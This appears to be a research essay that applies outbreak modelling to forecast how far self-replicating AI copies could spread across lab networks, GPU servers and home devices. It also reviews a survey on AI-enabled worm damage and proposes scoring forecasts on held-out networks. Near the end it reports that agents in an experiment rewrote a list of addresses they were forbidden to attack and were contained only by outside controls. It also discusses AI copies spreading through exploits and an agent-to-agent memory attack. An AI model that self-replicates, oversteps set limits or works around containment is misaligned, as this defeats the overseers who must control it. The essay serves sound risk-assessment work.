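Epidemiologists faced the same problem with SARS. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* drew each input from a range and got a median *R* of 1.10, with half of the values between 0.43 and 2.41 and a 53% chance that *R* was above 1. With Toronto's control measures, the median fell to 0.58, but at least a quarter of the values were still above 1. Toronto did control its outbreak, but a forecast that gave a substantial chance of failure wasn't necessarily bad.

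### The procedure

The first step is to fix the time span and the scenario, meaning who launches the copies and how many, which model they run, what machines they can reach, and what outcome counts. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* argues for practical definitions of a severe epidemic, and the same idea works here. "More than 1,000 machines within 90 days" is clearer than "a major outbreak", and a company might prefer "more copies than our staff can remove in a week".

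Next, each factor needs a probability distribution. Test counts can supply one directly. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, 9 successes in 47 runs give a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 39. Where hosts differ, testers can estimate a separate reproduction number for each pair of host types. *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks* divides the number of infections that one group causes in another by the number of infected individuals in the first group, and uses a gamma distribution for the uncertainty. A lognormal distribution is convenient for guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The exact shape may matter less than the range. When Halstead and Righetti switched between lognormal and beta distributions in their model of conventional worms, median damages typically changed by less than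 20%.

The forecaster then draws one value for every factor and runs the forecast with that set. Factors that tend to vary together should be drawn together. For instance, when many machines are neglected, a high usable share should usually come with slow removal. More factors create more such links to get wrong, which is one reason Halstead and Righetti recommend keeping models simple.

While there are few copies, the simulation should follow each one, giving it a random lifetime and a random number of successors. A model that tracks only averages can't show that the same starting conditions can lead to either early fade-out or wide spread. Craft, Beyer and Haydon (2013), in *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak*, note that outbreaks with an *R* between 1 and 2 have a reasonable chance of either outcome. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states*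 simulates 10,000 cholera outbreaks this way, each beginning with three cases, and reports how many stay below 20.

The number of successors should also vary from copy to copy. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied an attack that passes between AI agents through shared memory. Of 318 infected agents, 53% infected no other agents, and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. If we treat all runs as complete outbreaks, the 53% corresponds to a negative binomial *k* of roughly 0.8, close to the geometric distribution. These agents passed on malicious content and didn't copy themselves, so this *k* is only a starting point for AI copies.

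Once about 100 copies are active, chance extinction is unlikely unless *R* is very close to 1. Even with an *R* of 1.05, the geometric distribution gives less than a 1% chance that 100 lines all die out. The simulation can then switch to average rates. Let *N* be the number of usable machines at the start, *S* the number still usable and untouched, *I* the number hosting a copy, *b* the number of new copies that each copy makes per day at first, *μ* the patching rate and *L* the average life of a copy:

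d*S*/d*t* = −*bSI*/*N* − *μS*

d*I*/d*t* = *bSI*/*N* − *I*/*L*

For agents that can use many flaws, it is simpler to set *μ* to zero and use the steady share of machines that have an open flaw under ongoing patching.

After many draws, the share of runs that reach the chosen threshold is the chance of takeoff. *Reducing transmission in multiple settings is required to eliminate the risk* describes this method and a quicker one, which calculates the chance from a branching process. With 10,000 draws, a takeoff chance of 4% has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. The doubling time and reach, each with a range, should come from the runs that took off.

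### Inputs for three cases

A published *R* can look like a measurement even when it is partly assumed. *AgentWorm* (2026), another study of attacks that spread between AI agents, multiplies measured success rates of 40% to 84% by an assumed five contacts per cycle to get an *R* between 2.0 and 4.2. These values count only one cycle of contacts. With recovery at 5% per cycle, the paper gets values of 21 to 32 over the whole time an agent stays infected.

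The next table therefore labels every input for three cases: the 33-machine laboratory network with defenders added, internet servers that can run a model, and cheap home devices.

| Case | Input | 90% range | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network | Usable machines | 33 | Measured |
| | Success rate per attempt | 28% to 33% | Measured, from 306 copies in 996 attempts |
| | Attempts per copy per day | 0.8 to 8 | Assumed; the average was about 0.8 |
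| | Days before removal | 1 to 30 | Assumed |
| Internet servers | Usable servers | 100 to 100,000 | Assumed |
| | Success rate per attempt | 5% to 50% | Assumed; 33% on a planted flaw |
| | Time to check an address | 1 to 100 seconds | Assumed |
| | Days before removal | 1 to 100 | Assumed |
| Home devices | Usable devices | 200,000 to 20 million | Assumed; one botnet held 2 million |
| | Success rate per attempt | 2% to 50% | Assumed |
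| | Days per attack | 0.5 to 8 | Assumed |
| | Days before removal | 0.5 to 50 | Assumed; Mozi infections averaged 2 |

Only two of the twelve inputs are measurements, and both are from the laboratory.

The formula for *R* differs slightly in each case. In the laboratory network, *R* is attempts per day × days before removal × success rate. For servers, *R* is the number of addresses a copy checks before removal × the share that are usable × success rate, because usable servers are so rare that the copy spends nearly all its time searching. For home devices, *R* is days before removal × success rate ÷ days per attack, because a copy would usually find its next target long before the slow model had finished attacking the last one. The home-device case also assumes that a small model can fit on one device and do the whole job, which no published test has shown.

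All the inputs are treated as lognormal and independent, so their ranges combine by a simple rule. If the 90% range of each input extends a factor *f* above and below its median, the range of *R* extends a factor *F*, where

(log *F*)² = the sum of all the (log *f*)²

For the servers, the four factors are 32, 10, 10 and 3.2. In powers of ten these are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Their squares sum to 4.5, and the square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the range of *R* extends 2.1 powers of ten, or a factor of about 130, on either side of the median.

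### Results for the three cases

The table gives medians with 90% ranges in brackets. The chance of takeoff is for a single starting copy and assumes the geometric offspring distribution. Doubling time and reach cover only the cases that take off. The reach estimates also assume that conditions stay the same until the spread ends and that cleaned machines can't host another copy.

| | Laboratory network with defenders | Internet servers | Home devices |
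|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | 4.3 (0.5 to 33) | 0.01 (0.0001 to 1.3) | 0.25 (0.01 to 6) |
| Chance that *R* exceeds 1 | 88% | 6% | 23% |
| Chance of takeoff | 64% | 4% | 13% |
| Doubling time | 22 hours (7 hours to 4 days) | 7 days (9 hours to 4 months) | 6 days (18 hours to 7 weeks) |
| Reach | Most of the 33 machines | 66,000 (4,000 to 1 million) | 1.8 million (160,000 to 19 million) |

We can make a much firmer forecast for the laboratory network if nobody removes the copies, because Guan and colleagues ran that experiment 15 times. Copies spread in every run, so we put the chance of takeoff at 80% or more. Runs reached 20.4 machines on average. If the reported ±3.2 is a standard deviation, another seven-day run should reach between 15 and 26 machines nine times out of ten. When we add defenders, whose speed nobody has measured, we forecast that one launch in three fails.

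The server results show why all the outputs should come from the same draws. The median number of usable servers is about 3,200, but the median reach after a takeoff is 66,000, because spread takes off mainly in draws where usable servers are common. A forecaster who calculated the chance of a takeoff and its reach separately would underestimate the reach about twentyfold. The top of the range, a million servers, is about half of all existing GPU servers, so the lognormal distribution probably gives too much weight to values near that end.

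Correlation between factors also affects the forecast. If the logarithms of the usable share and the time before removal have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that *R* exceeds 1 in the server case rises from 6% to 9%.

The choice of model can matter more than that. The server case assumes that copies search addresses at random. If they had the addresses of usable servers from the start, as the agents in Palisade's tests did, the median *R* would be about 42. A 10% chance that they did would raise the overall probability that *R* exceeds 1 from 6% to 15%. A forecaster who is unsure which model applies should run both and weight the results by how likely each model is.

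A time limit would considerably change the reach for home devices. One copy has to double about 21 times to reach 2 million devices, which would take more than a year in nearly a fifth of the takeoffs. A one-year forecast would therefore have a much lower minimum than the one in the table.

### Ranking the inputs

Forecasters can also use the rule for combining ranges to rank the inputs, because each input's share of the sum of squares is its share of the uncertainty in *R*.

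| Input | Laboratory network | Internet servers | Home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before removal | 69% | 22% | 54% |
| Usable share | None | 50% | None |
| Success rate per attempt | Under 1% | 6% | 26% |
| Time per attempt or check | 31% | 22% | 20% |

The number of usable home devices doesn't affect *R* in this model, but it accounts for most of the uncertainty about reach. Removal is important in all three cases, but neither main experiment measured it.

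The success rate, which replication tests measure, comes last in two of the three cases. Improvements in it can still matter. The rise from 6% to 81% that Air and colleagues measured across Anthropic's Opus models multiplies *R* by 13.5, or by 14.5 with the unrounded counts. But even an increase that large can leave a forecast inconclusive.

Suppose that a copy checks one machine every ten seconds over a ten-day life, for a total of 86,400, and that attacks take no extra time. The share of machines it can use is somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand.

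| Success rate | Range of *R* | Chance that *R* exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.005 to 5 | 19% |
| 81% | 0.07 to 70 | 65% |

Both ranges include 1, so we can't tell from either test result whether copies would spread. Suppose a survey of real machines narrows the usable share to within a factor of two of the middle of its range, about one in 32,000. At a success rate of 6%, *R* would almost certainly be below 1, and at 81% it would have a 97% chance of being above 1. The model's improvement from 6% to 81% would then change the forecast, so better estimates of the usable share make replication tests more informative.

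In the server case, a survey that found 100,000 usable servers would raise the chance that *R* exceeds 1 from 6% to 29%. If it found only 100, the chance would be close to zero.

### GovAI's forecast of worm damage

Halstead and Righetti's report for GovAI is the closest published equivalent of such a forecast. It covers only conventional worms and contains no *R*, but it addresses the same problem of turning a test result into an estimate of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that this is hard because no existing cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to particular threats, so early risk models have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

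Halstead and Righetti start from a hypothetical test result. They suppose that a study finds AI enabling a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months. An elite exploit gives extensive control over widely used software, on more than 10 million systems, without the victim doing anything. Their model then divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each class has a capability, which is the chance that it could launch a data-damaging worm, and a willingness, which is the chance that at least one member would do so if able. The chance of an attack in a year is

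1 − the product, over all classes, of (1 − capability × willingness)

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage.

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people to a survey and paid respondents about $700 each on average. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 8 cybersecurity experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 respondents, only 4 of them experts. They recruited experts based on availability and don't consider them representative.

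According to the risk model, the hypothetical capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Respondents also estimated the risk directly. The median expert put the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if AI had the capability, 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. With the capability, the median expert's estimate of expected damage from all such attacks rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

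Halstead and Righetti find even the lower figures in those pairs implausible, because past attacks imply about $1 billion a year. They trust the risk model and the estimates for single attacks more.

Respondents agreed fairly well on the overall size of the risk but much less on its causes. The median expert thought there was a 35% chance that one of the most capable states would be willing to launch such a worm within a year. The median superforecaster said 5%, and Halstead and Righetti said 3%. For well-known criminal groups, their estimates were 60%, 90% and 4%, respectively. Some experts gave second-tier cyber states such as North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%.

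If we put each group's median answers into the formula, the chance of an attack in a year without further AI progress is about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Nearly all of the experts' 38% comes from states, while criminal groups account for a good part of the superforecasters' 26%. Which attackers a government watched would therefore depend on which of these two groups it believed.

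*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes further in linking test scores to risk. It maps benchmark results to individual risk factors, uses ranges from nine experts, and combines them in a simulation. This is closer to the procedure here, although the mapping still depends on judgement.

### Overtaken within months

The survey also asked when AI would reach the hypothetical capability. The median answer was 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters according to the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 according to its main text. Halstead and Righetti write that the forecasts "now appear conservative", because Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared a few months after the survey ended.

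Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti don't think the threshold has been met, since nobody had released a model like Mythos without safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it.

Forecasts of AI copies should therefore put a wide range around last year's success rate or an expert's guess at next year's. The problem is smaller for the damage estimates, which assume the capability and describe what would follow.

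### Do such numbers give false precision?

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that readers may put too much weight on a number, and that a single figure can hide deep uncertainty and disagreement. They answer that the main alternative, qualitative judgement, is also subject to bias, and that numbers make it clear where people disagree. They publish wide ranges and ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides.

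Their own survey supports the point about disagreement. If the groups had only described the risk as "serious", nobody would have learned that they differed tenfold on the willingness of states. The point about ranges is weaker, because a range shows what the forecaster thought possible and can be too narrow. With four experts, one answer can also move the median a long way.

The server forecast has the same weakness, because its 6% depends on the assumption that there are 100 to 100,000 usable servers. Widening that range to between 10 and a million, which also seems reasonable, raises the forecast to 13%. A change from 6% to 8% would therefore mean little, as would a comparison with a regulator's limit of 5%. But the forecast does support the claims that random searching for GPU servers would probably fail and that the number of usable servers is the first thing to measure.

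On balance, the reply seems right for decisions that depend on orders of magnitude, as long as the number is always reported with its list of assumptions. The objection is stronger when someone uses the number as a threshold for releasing a model.

### Scoring forecasts on held-out networks

A record of past accuracy would best answer doubts about precision. Halstead and Righetti's survey can't provide one, because many of its questions were conditional on a hypothetical test result and nobody will score the answers. They note that the lack of incentives and feedback may have made the forecasts less accurate.

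Forecasts of spread are easier to score because researchers can run an outbreak in an isolated network. One team could measure agents' success rates on a public set of machines. A second team would build new networks and keep them secret. Forecasters would receive the measured rates and a description of each network, including how many machines it has and how quickly defenders respond. They would submit their forecasts before anyone ran the agents.

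The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions, such as whether spread takes off. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 6% scores 0.004 if spread doesn't take off and 0.88 if it does. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

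For forecasts of the number of copies, the interval score rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. On a scale of powers of ten, a forecast of 10 to 40 copies has a width of 0.6, and a forecast of 1 to 40 has a width of 1.6. If the result is 20 copies, it falls inside both ranges, so the narrow forecast scores 0.6 and the wide one 1.6. If the result is 5, the narrow forecast scores 6.6 and the wide one still scores 1.6.

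The Toronto data show an error that such a test could expose. With 0.8 attempts per copy per day and a 31% success rate, independent copies would multiply from one to about six in a week, but the runs produced about 20 new copies on average. Both inputs are averages from the experiment, so the error lies in the model, which assumes a constant pace per copy and ignores the shared pool of GPUs. A forecaster who knew the size of the pool could have predicted roughly linear growth.

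The networks should differ in the factors that nobody has tested well. Some could have one usable machine in five and others one in fifty, and defenders could respond within an hour or within a week. Every set of forecasts should also include a simple baseline, such as a forecast that uses Palisade's assumption that copies are never lost and targets never run out. If the full procedure isn't more accurate than the baseline, its extra inputs aren't improving the forecast.

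One network isn't enough to test a forecaster, because all the runs on it share its peculiarities. Over 20 networks, a good forecaster's 90% ranges should contain each network's average result about 18 times. They would contain it 15 or fewer times only about 4% of the time, so a total that low would suggest the ranges were too narrow. Guan and colleagues ran 15 week-long outbreaks at once on 30 GPUs. On the same hardware, 20 networks with 15 runs each would take about 20 weeks.

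They have promised to release their test environment, which would make it much easier to build a held-out test. The released network couldn't serve as that test, because forecasters could tune their models to it, but other teams could use the software to build new networks. Those networks would still need strong isolation, because agents in the Toronto experiment rewrote a list of addresses they weren't supposed to attack, and only controls outside the agents' reach contained them.

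Good scores in a test network would show that a forecaster can correctly predict spread from known inputs. They wouldn't show that the forecaster knows how many usable servers are on the internet, because whoever builds the test network sets its number of usable servers in advance.
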